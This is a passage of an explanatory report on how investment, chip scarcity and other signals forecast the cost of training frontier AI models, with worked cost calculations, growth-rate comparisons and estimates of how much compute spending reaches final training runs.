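# How well investment and chip scarcity forecast the cost of training frontier AI models

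## What does it cost to train a frontier model, and which signals are meant to predict it?

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable models of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train them for weeks or months on thousands of accelerators, chips built for AI work such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The computing power (compute) this takes has become very expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about $40 million. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg), a chart based on data from the research group Epoch AI, shows that by July 2026 the most expensive known run cost roughly ten times as much. Developers seldom publish these costs, so forecasters also use outside signals to predict them, chiefly investment in AI and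 the scarcity of chips.

Future costs matter because they determine who can train frontier models. If past growth continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) warn in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that influence over the technology could then concentrate in a few large organisations. Costs also affect how many developers fall under regulation, because some AI rules apply only when training uses more than a set amount of computation, and the price of that computation determines how many developers can afford to exceed it.

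### Four quantities that go by the same name

"Training cost" can mean at least four things, and their amounts can differ tenfold or more for the same developer in the same year.

The narrowest measure of training cost covers only the final run, which produces the model that the company releases. It includes pre-training, the long first phase on a very large body of data, and post-training, the later phases that shape the model's behaviour. It excludes all earlier experiments. The $40 million figure for GPT-4 is of this kind. It is also amortised, meaning that it counts energy and only the share of the hardware's price that the run used up, since the chips went on to do other work. Cottier and colleagues found that pricing such runs at public cloud rates gives figures about twice as high on average.

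R&D compute includes the final training run as well as small-scale experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that are never released. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research cost was spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure. The final runs of the models OpenAI released took only about a tenth of the total, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

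A developer's total compute bill also includes inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. Inference added $1.8 billion to OpenAI's bill in 2024. Anthropic's bill has been much better documented since the company filed to go public in October 2026. It recorded $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimated from the filing that less than a third of this expense went to serving customers.

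The last measure is the purchase price of the cluster, which covers all the chips, servers and networking used for the run. For GPT-4 this was about $800 million, or twenty times the amortised cost of the run. Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised figure for judging the economics of a model over time, and the purchase price for judging how much capital a newcomer would need. Upfront costs have grown a great deal since GPT-4. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre now costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

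None of the four includes salaries, though research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the full development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined closely. Company accounts normally include pay in research and development expense, which is one reason to be careful with them. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* reports about $19 billion of this expense for 2025, but that figure is not a measure of R&D compute.

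Denain and Wu note that people who talk about the cost of training a frontier model often mean the final run. Most published financial figures describe one of the other three quantities. A forecaster therefore needs a conversion factor to estimate the cost of a training run from a company's total bill or the price of a data centre, and that factor may change from year to year.

### From arithmetic to dollars

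Analysts count the calculation in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into money as follows:

> cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × GPU-hour price

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's theoretical top speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, which is below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The GPU-hour price is the cost of renting one GPU for one hour.

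A hypothetical developer trains a model using 5×10^26 FLOP, about as much as xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. The developer rents Nvidia H100s for $2 an hour each and achieves 35% of their peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second.

- Each chip performs 9.89×10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 3.46×10^14 useful FLOP per second, or about 1.25×10^18 per hour.
- The run needs 5×10^26 ÷ 1.25×10^18 ≈ 400 million GPU-hours.
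- At $2 each, those hours cost about $0.8 billion.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 167 days to finish the training run. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At an illustrative $30,000 apiece, the cluster's chips would cost $3 billion, not including servers, networking or buildings.

The estimate depends heavily on inputs that outsiders rarely know. For pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, Denain and Wu use ranges of 15 to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for price. With those ranges, the hypothetical run costs between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model generates many attempts and learns from scores on them, achieves even lower utilisation, so a run that relies heavily on it costs more per FLOP.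 Training in the less precise FP8 format, for which Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 1.513×10^15 FLOP per second, would reduce the cost of the example to about $0.5 billion at the same utilisation.

When the number of chips is easier to find than the number of FLOP, an analyst can skip the division and multiply chips by hours by the hourly price per chip. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The top of both ranges gives 396 million GPU-hours, nearly the same as the hypothetical run.

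### Which terms a boom or a shortage could move

Investment booms and chip shortages affect training cost indirectly, through the terms of the formula, and these effects can push the cost in opposite directions.

| Term | Investment boom | Chip shortage |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Rises, if developers spend the money on larger runs | Falls, if developers cannot get enough chips |
| Peak FLOP per second | Rises, if the money buys newer chips | Stagnates, if older chips stay in service |
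| Utilisation | Little direct effect | Could go either way: more effort to avoid waste, but more use of second-choice hardware |
| GPU-hour price | Rises while demand outruns supply; may fall once new capacity opens | Rises for anyone without a fixed contract |

The H800 is an example of second-choice hardware. It matches the H100's peak speed but has slower connections between chips, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation.

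The most important line in the table is probably the one for FLOP, because developers choose how large a run to make. Suppose a shortage raises the rent in the example from $2 to $3 an hour. A developer who goes ahead with the same run pays $1.2 billion instead of $0.8 billion, while one with a fixed budget of $0.8 billion still spends that amount but trains with a third less compute. If the shortage also halves the number of chips available for the same number of days, the run shrinks to 2.5×10^26 FLOP and costs $0.6 billion, which is 25% less than the original run even though the rent is 50% higher.

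An investment boom more clearly raises training costs, at least at first, because it funds larger runs and drives up the price of scarce chips. But developers may spend the money on inference, experiments or capacity that opens years later, in which case the final training run may not grow as fast as investment.

### Money signals and scarcity signals

The signals that forecasters use fall into two families. Money signals record what investors and companies are willing to pay for AI.

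Funding rounds show how much a developer has raised, not how much it has spent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing as showing $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Capital spending, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, would spend nearly $700 billion on capex in 2026, with part going to leases and power contracts for later years.

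Compute commitments are signed promises to buy or lease computing capacity in the future. They look like the most direct evidence of future spending, though even their size can be hard to determine. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from an Anthropic filing, and Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the same filing.

Debt terms show how risky lenders think those promises are. In one $34.5 billion financing of TPUs for Anthropic, the chip company Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt, and the largest part of it paid 5.75%. Lenders without the guarantee, who would also be repaid after the others, received 8.5%, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

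Share prices move faster than the other money signals and are the furthest removed from any training run. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, three companies that supply AI computing capacity, fell by more than 30% in October 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its compute expense had almost quadrupled in a year. A forecaster could have drawn opposite conclusions from these two signals.

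Scarcity signals show how hard compute is to get. Lead times are the waits between order and delivery. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that construction alone takes about two years for a one-gigawatt data centre. Capacity is sold out when suppliers have nothing left to rent or sell for some period. Axios judged in April 2026 that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Component bottlenecks are shortages further up the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a finding that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside the processor), not by the processors themselves.

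Rental prices are the scarcity signal closest to training cost, because the cost formula includes the price of a GPU-hour. Forward prices, which buyers and sellers agree on today for compute to be delivered later, provide the same signal for future periods. But large developers usually own their hardware or rent it under private agreements, so they may not pay the public price.

Investment and chip scarcity signals overlap. Chip rental prices may rise because supply has fallen or because investment has surged, and these causes have different implications for the size of the next training run.

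### Four tests of a signal

A signal is useful to a forecaster only so far as it passes four tests.

1. It has to move before costs do. When Denain and Wu compare a developer's spending with its models, they match each period of spending to models released one quarter later. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 became public in late October, by which time models trained with that money could already be on sale. An order for a data centre that takes two years to build gives far more warning.
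2. It has to point in the right direction. Scarcity signals are the doubtful case, because the same rise in rents can go with a $1.2 billion run or a $0.6 billion one.
3. It has to move by a proportionate amount. A signal need not equal the cost of a training run, and one that is always ten times too large would serve perfectly well. What matters is whether the ratio holds steady.
4. It has to add something to the trend baseline, the forecast obtained by simply extending the past growth of training costs, which Epoch AI currently puts at 3.5 times a year. A signal that predicts a large increase is of no help if the trend already implied the same increase.

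The test against the baseline is the most demanding and the easiest to overlook. Hyperscaler capital spending quadrupled between GPT-4's release and early 2026, and the cost of the most expensive training run grew about tenfold between that release and July 2026. Two series that both rise this steeply will appear closely related whether or not one helps predict the other. A signal is useful mainly for predicting when costs will depart from the trend, either by rising faster or by stalling.

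These tests are hard to apply because the training costs used in the comparison are themselves mostly estimates. Poleg's chart of record-setting runs covers only some models, and its past values can change as Epoch AI adds more. Developers may provide better data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public reporting on how a developer divides up its compute, which would at least show how much of its compute spending goes into building new models.

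## How are past training costs estimated and future ones forecast?

Developers don't regularly report what their training runs cost, so outsiders estimate the cost from public information such as the type of chip, the length of the run and the price at which such chips sold. The study by Cottier and colleagues remains the most detailed public account of how to do this. Their data stop at the end of 2023, so their results are out of date, but Epoch AI still uses their method for the cost column of its model database.

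### Pricing a run after the fact

Cottier and colleagues began with a database of 796 notable models. They kept the 276 that appeared between October 2015 and December 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. From these, they selected the 45 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models when they were released. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental prices, covering 24 kinds of chip.

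To get the amortised cost, their preferred measure, Cottier and colleagues work in four steps:

1. They price the hardware. They take the earliest known price of the GPU, multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Google's TPUs had no sale price, so they used about $5,000 a chip, an average of the estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU.
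2. They write the hardware down to its value at the start of training. Chips lose value as better ones appear, and the assumed rate is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip that is one year old when training starts is therefore worth about 72% of its price.
3. They charge the run for the value lost while it lasted, using the formula below.
4. They add energy, which is chip-hours times the power each chip draws, the overhead for cooling and power distribution, and the electricity price.

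> hardware cost ≈ value per chip at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation (0.14 × ln 10).

The hypothetical run of 400 million H100-hours from the previous section illustrates the method. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023. The server and network bring that to about $60,500, and a year of depreciation lowers it to $43,800. Each H100-hour of training then uses up $1.61 of hardware. Electricity at an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 8 cents, since a chip and its share of the server draw roughly one kilowatt. The run therefore costs just under $0.7 billion, compared with $0.8 billion if the chips were rented at $2 an hour each.

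The cloud method is simpler and multiplies chip-hours by a rental price. Cottier and colleagues picked the developer's most likely cloud provider and the price closest to the date when the developer would have arranged the hardware. They normally used the rate for a three-year commitment, even for short runs, because quotes they requested from cloud companies showed that customers can negotiate well below the list price.

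For four models (GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), they also estimated a fuller cost that includes experiments and staff. They assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, and that a researcher or engineer costs a median of $330,000 a year including equity. By this measure, the hardware for all of GPT-4's development cost about $90 million, up from $4 million for GPT-3. Hardware made up roughly half to two-thirds of the fuller cost, energy 2 to 6%, and staff nearly all the rest.

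For final runs alone, chips made up 44% of the cost on average, the rest of the servers 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. With these shares, a 30% rise in hardware prices would add about 27% to the cost of a run, whereas a 30% rise in the price of electricity would add less than 3%. A power shortage can still hold back training, but by delaying data centres rather than by raising the electricity bill.

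Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Estimating costs from cloud prices instead gave a factor of 2.6. Leaving out models trained on TPUs, whose costs are the least certain, raised the amortised figure to 2.9. A later revision of the paper reduced the sample to 41 models and left the main estimate at 2.4.

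The costs of individual models are much less certain than the growth rate, because an error that affects all models equally would leave the growth rate unchanged. The estimate for a GPU-trained model could be three or four times too high or too low, and the error for a TPU-trained model could be fivefold. Outsiders can check these estimates against true costs for only a few models. For one of these, OPT-175B, the developers' logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the cloud method gives $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million.

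### Is the trend 2.4 or 3.5 times a year?

The newer growth rate of 3.5 times a year comes from a November 2026 update by Epoch AI, which gives neither an uncertainty interval nor the period it covers. A separate Epoch AI table of model costs still lists the older rate of 2.4 times. The most expensive run in that table is Grok 4, at $500 million in July 2025. Two years of growth from there gives $2.9 billion at the older rate and $6.1 billion at the newer one. Any claim that a market signal forecasts costs better than the trend therefore depends on which rate the forecaster uses.

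One way to check the newer rate is to derive it from its parts. The cost of a run is the compute it uses divided by compute per dollar, so cost growth is roughly compute growth divided by growth in compute per dollar.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 4–6× (90%) | since 2020 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66× (90%) | early 2023 to end of 2025 |
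| Training cost, as Epoch AI puts it | 3.5× | none stated | none stated |
| Training cost, as Cottier and colleagues put it | 2.4× | 2.0–3.1× (95%) | 2016 to 2023 |

Dividing the compute rate of 5 by the chip rate of 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to the published 3.5. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the compute rate covers a longer period than the chip rate, and pairing opposite ends of their intervals gives results from 2.4 to 4.4. That range overstates the uncertainty, since both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions at once, but it shows that they are compatible with the older rate.

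Progress was also very uneven around the average of 1.49. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. If compute grew steadily at 5 times a year, costs would have grown 4.7 times a year in the slow period and 2.5 times in the fast one. A new chip generation can therefore change the cost trend considerably even if investors are no more or less enthusiastic.

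The chip index and training compute are also measured in different units. The index multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that runs twice as fast in 8-bit format as in 16-bit scores the same in both. In training compute, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. When developers switch to a lower precision, they get more FLOP per dollar, but the simple division leaves out this saving. Costs would therefore grow more slowly than 3.4 times a year during the switch.

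The increase from 2.4 to 3.5 does not prove that costs have accelerated, because the samples also differ. The compute trend follows the five largest language models at any time, while Cottier and colleagues used the top ten models of any kind, including image generators and game-playing systems. The choice of sample can matter more than the choice of period. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that costs grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, but by a factor of 1.6 a year among 25 large-scale systems from late 2015 onwards.

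Two rough comparisons suggest that costs have recently grown closer to 3.5 times a year than 2.4. The cost of the most expensive known training run rose from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $500 million for Grok 4 in July 2025, which is growth of about 3.0 times a year. Total compute spending, which includes serving customers, is growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times a year at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. A baseline of 3 to 3.5 times a year seems reasonable for now, though 2.4 is a serious possibility.

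### What each forecasting method takes for granted

Trend extension assumes that one of these growth rates will continue. For compute, Epoch AI recommends starting with growth of 4 to 5 times a year, before allowing for any bottlenecks or speed-ups. The same approach can forecast how many models will pass a given threshold. Epoch AI projected around 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, up from one in February 2025. Forecasters don't need to know why costs have grown, but they must assume that the causes will persist. The method is therefore hard to beat in ordinary years, but it can't predict when the trend will change.

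Forecasters can also start from the supply of chips. They count the chips that manufacturers will sell, allow for the delay before those chips are running, and then estimate what share will go to a frontier developer and what share of that will go to one training run. Sales and installation are fairly well documented. Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter. Forecasters largely have to guess how the chips are divided. Dedicated AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic used only a small fraction of the total, and Google DeepMind used perhaps a little under half of Google's share.

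Data-centre plans can be used to estimate training costs at particular sites. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If a developer used all of Colossus 2 for nine months, at $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $19 billion. Using a quarter of the site for three months would cost $1.6 billion. The twelvefold gap comes entirely from assumptions about how much of the site is used and for how long, which satellite images can't show. The $2 rate is also doubtful, since newer chips deliver the same computation more cheaply than an H100.

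The capacity of one site is not a firm upper limit on a training run. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

Forecasts can also start from power, because construction permits and grid connections are often public years ahead. Cottier and colleagues found that the power capacity of frontier training clusters grew by a factor of 2.2 each year. They extended that trend from Gemini Ultra's 35 megawatts and projected a one-gigawatt training run in 2028.

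A forecaster converting power to compute must also assume how much training each megawatt supports. Over ten years, hardware became 12 times more energy-efficient, lower-precision formats added another factor of 8, and longer runs a factor of 4, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Together these roughly halved the power needed per unit of training compute each year. These gains will not all continue at that pace, because number formats can lose only so many bits before training suffers. Power-based forecasts that extend the combined rate will overestimate future compute and misjudge its cost.

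A third group of forecasts rests on assumptions about how much the leading developer is willing to spend on one run, how fast that budget will grow, and where it must stop growing, often at some share of gross domestic product (GDP). US GDP is about $30 trillion, so a ceiling of 1% would be about $300 billion, or 600 times the cost of Grok 4. Costs would reach this ceiling in about five years from July 2025 if they grew 3.5 times a year, and in a little over seven if they grew 2.4 times a year. The ceiling therefore hardly affects a forecast two years ahead, which depends instead on the assumed growth of the budget.

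Cottier and colleagues name investment as a possible bottleneck to that growth, because developers will struggle to raise enough capital unless investors believe that AI's economic returns justify the cost. Data on funding rounds, capital spending and debt terms could in principle improve on extrapolating the trend by replacing an assumed budget with a measured one, although much of the money goes to things other than training runs.

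Finally, forecasters quote executives, who know their own companies' plans. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion on one within the next two years. Cottier and colleagues took the first figure to mean an amortised cost, which put it well above their trend. If he meant the purchase price of the cluster, the figure was unremarkable, since the hardware for GPT-4 had already cost about $800 million. Anyone using such a statement has to guess which cost the speaker meant. They also have to assume that a company trying to raise money has no reason to exaggerate, which is especially hard to defend.

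### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Part of the growth in training compute has come from running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates from 38 frontier language models that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020 (90% interval: 1.3 to 1.5). Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because long runs have an opportunity cost.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more training time but commits the developer to older chips and older algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length L is proportional to:

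> L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is 1/g years, where g is the combined continuous annual rate at which algorithms and hardware price-performance improve. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold each year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer who trained for longer would have done better to start later with improved methods.

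The result is sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress, which could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 6 times a year. At 6 times, the same formula gives less than six months. Epoch AI's interval for the longest sensible run is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and it expects run lengths to reach the limit around May 2027 on the current trend. Its interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached the limit already. If the limit is one year instead, Epoch AI's date is March 2029.

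If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6. Because computation also gets cheaper by a factor of 1.49 a year, costs would grow 2.4 times a year, which happens to be the rate Cottier and colleagues found for the earlier period. After two years, the largest run would cost about half as much as it would if run length had kept growing.

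Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster. The amortised cost would then stay on trend, because it depends on total chip-hours, whether they come from more chips or longer runs. But the purchase price of the cluster and the demand for chips would rise faster than before. With runs of fixed length, training compute could keep growing 5 times a year only if the computing power of the largest training clusters grew at the same rate. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, so frontier runs would need a rapidly rising share of the world's new chips. Chip supply could therefore be more useful for forecasting costs once runs can no longer get longer than it was before.

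### How reliable is the record of past costs?

Forecasters have very few cost estimates for recent closed models to test their predictions against. Epoch AI's cost table has only one entry after August 2024, Grok 4. It contains no OpenAI model after GPT-4, no Google model after Gemini 1.5 Pro and no Anthropic models. Epoch AI's wider database has a cost estimate for 225 of its 3,731 models and a utilisation figure for 63.

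The available estimates can be very rough. Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates by confidence. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. It rates its estimates for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 as speculative, in GPT-4's case because the details of the run come from second-hand reports. The Grok 4 estimate, which strongly affects recent trends, relies largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as "often vague". At a growth rate of 3.5 times a year, costs take about 2.7 years to grow 31-fold, so a forecaster cannot tell from a single speculative estimate whether costs are a year ahead of the trend or a year behind it.

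The gaps are probably not random either, because developers choose what to disclose, and a missing model may well have cost more than any on the list. When the highest known training cost doesn't rise for a year, developers are more likely to have withheld information than to have stopped increasing their spending, given how fast their compute bills have grown.

It is hard to test whether GPU rental prices predict training costs because many of the "actual" costs already include a rental price. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, a range it chose to match the general market rate of about $2. Its formula for converting FLOP into dollars also includes a rental price.

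This makes the comparison partly circular, because the result can reflect the analyst's choice of price rather than the developer's bill. Suppose market rents double while a developer keeps paying a fixed rate under an old contract. If the analyst updates the rental price in the formula, the estimated training cost will double, and rents will seem to have predicted it perfectly. If the analyst leaves the price at $2, rents will seem to have no effect, even for a developer who did pay more.

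The amortised method avoids market rents but is almost bound to understate the effect of scarcity. Cottier and colleagues use the earliest known price of each GPU and write it down at the same rate every year. In a shortage, old chips may hold their value or even gain, yet the estimated cost of training on them would still fall each year.

Some estimates of training compute are themselves based on cost. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from comments suggesting that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", so using that estimate to calculate the model's cost would be circular.

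A cleaner test would compare rental prices with quantities not derived from prices, such as the number of chips, the length of the run or a FLOP count based on the model's size and training data. It could then check what developers paid against their accounts, though these rarely list the cost of a single training run separately.

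## How much of AI investment reaches a training run?

By a rough estimate, one to five cents of every dollar spent on building AI data centres go to the final training runs of frontier models. The rest goes to buildings and power equipment, companies that don't train frontier models, serving customers, and experiments. Cloud companies and developers keep changing how they divide the money, which alters the cost of training even when total investment stays the same, so forecasters can't simply multiply investment by a fixed fraction.

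The chain from investment to training cost is a product:

> cost of final runs = capital spending × hardware share × frontier developers' share × R&D share × final-run share

Because the terms are multiplied together, a 20% rise in capital spending or in any one share raises the result by 20%.

### From data centres to hardware

The hyperscalers' capital spending reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Not all of it adds computing power for AI models. Some goes to maintaining existing systems, according to Axios. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would support its core business, which includes the systems that choose posts and adverts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

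A new AI data centre also needs much more than chips. Epoch AI models a typical one-gigawatt site and puts its total cost at about $8.5 billion a year, of which $0.9 billion is for running it. To turn purchase prices into yearly costs, the model charges 24% of the price of servers and networking each year. For buildings, which last longer, it charges 13%. With an up-front cost of $38 billion, these figures imply the price x of the servers and networking, in billions of dollars:

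> 0.24x + 0.13 × (38 − x) + 0.9 ≈ 8.5, so x ≈ 24

About 64% of the up-front spending therefore goes to servers and networking, and the other $14 billion or so goes to the building and its electrical works. This fits an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, that mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third of spending. The accelerators may cost only about $13 billion, if the rest of the server adds as much to the price of a chip as Cottier and colleagues assumed for older machines.

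Whether the building counts depends on the cost measure. The amortised method covers only hardware and energy, so it excludes a third of the investment at this first step. A rental price includes the building, because the owner has to recover its cost from tenants.

Investment and training costs also occur in different years. A company pays for a server once and then uses it for several years, so capital spending in 2026 will pay for training well beyond 2026. The cost charged to each year depends on how long the hardware lasts. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt site is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

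### From hardware to frontier developers

Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-supplied developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. It gives each total as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
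|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. If chips take one quarter to install, 16 million were running worldwide and the five developers' share was 38%. If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. But a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which start from the chips their parent companies had bought, and adjusting for this brings the share down to about 47%. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute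 (yet)* (2026) concluded earlier in the year. OpenAI alone used 10 to 15%.

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales that year, and uses those chips' specifications to convert electrical power into computing power. As a check, it also divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill by typical rental prices. The two methods gave 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at about 506,000 from the cloud bill and 384,000 from the power figures.

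For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. As a competitor, OpenAI had reason to distort the figure, so Epoch AI widens its interval. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about internal budgets. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% of Google's total. For Meta, it assumes that the frontier lab gets about half and that the systems that recommend content and adverts get the rest.

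A developer's share of compute can also differ from its share of spending. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, yet by the end of the year it had about two-thirds as much computing power. Its capacity may have arrived late in the year, and it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. Google DeepMind probably pays less than $1 for the equivalent of an H100-hour, because it uses Google's chips and pays no margin to an outside cloud company. A dollar invested at Google may therefore support twice as much training as a dollar spent through a cloud contract.

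### From developers to research

Developers use part of their compute to serve customers, and that share can change quickly. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion compute bill on R&D, or nearly three-quarters. In 2025, the bill grew to $16.3 billion, but only about half, some $8 billion, went to R&D. Total compute spending therefore grew 2.4-fold while R&D compute spending grew 1.6-fold. A forecaster who assumed both would grow at the same rate would have overestimated R&D compute spending for 2025 by about half. The comparison is approximate because the 2024 figure includes Epoch AI's guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over time.

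Anthropic seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60 to 40. It derived the inference figure indirectly from Anthropic's reported 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, assuming that the other 60% was the cost of running models for customers.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives firmer totals. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $18.808 billion over nine months, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing. Because these totals combine research with serving customers, they can't be used as a training cost, and Sacra warns that they can't be used to calculate a gross margin either.

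Downing estimates from the same filing that serving customers took less than a third of the expense in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least $6 billion for R&D and other internal uses. That six-month figure is about one and a half times the R&D figure for all of 2025. Part of the apparent shift from inference to R&D may come from comparing press reports with the company's own accounts, but a real shift is plausible because Anthropic's revenue grew fast enough to pay for more research.

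Developers could also shift compute from research to serving customers. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to generate tokens, the fragments of text that models process, is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. A developer that can sell every token it produces gives up revenue whenever it reserves chips for training. But developers may soon lose customers if they stop improving their models, so the R&D share of compute is unlikely to shrink very far.

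### From research to final runs

The last split, between final training runs and other R&D compute, matters most because it removes most of the remaining spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are very different companies from OpenAI, and spent only $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute, respectively.

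MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but neither reported the cost of its final runs separately. Denain and Wu therefore estimated the FLOP used for each released model and converted them into dollars. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, rental price and any uncertain FLOP counts. Each time, they used the same utilisation and price for every model because they assumed that market conditions affect all models alike.

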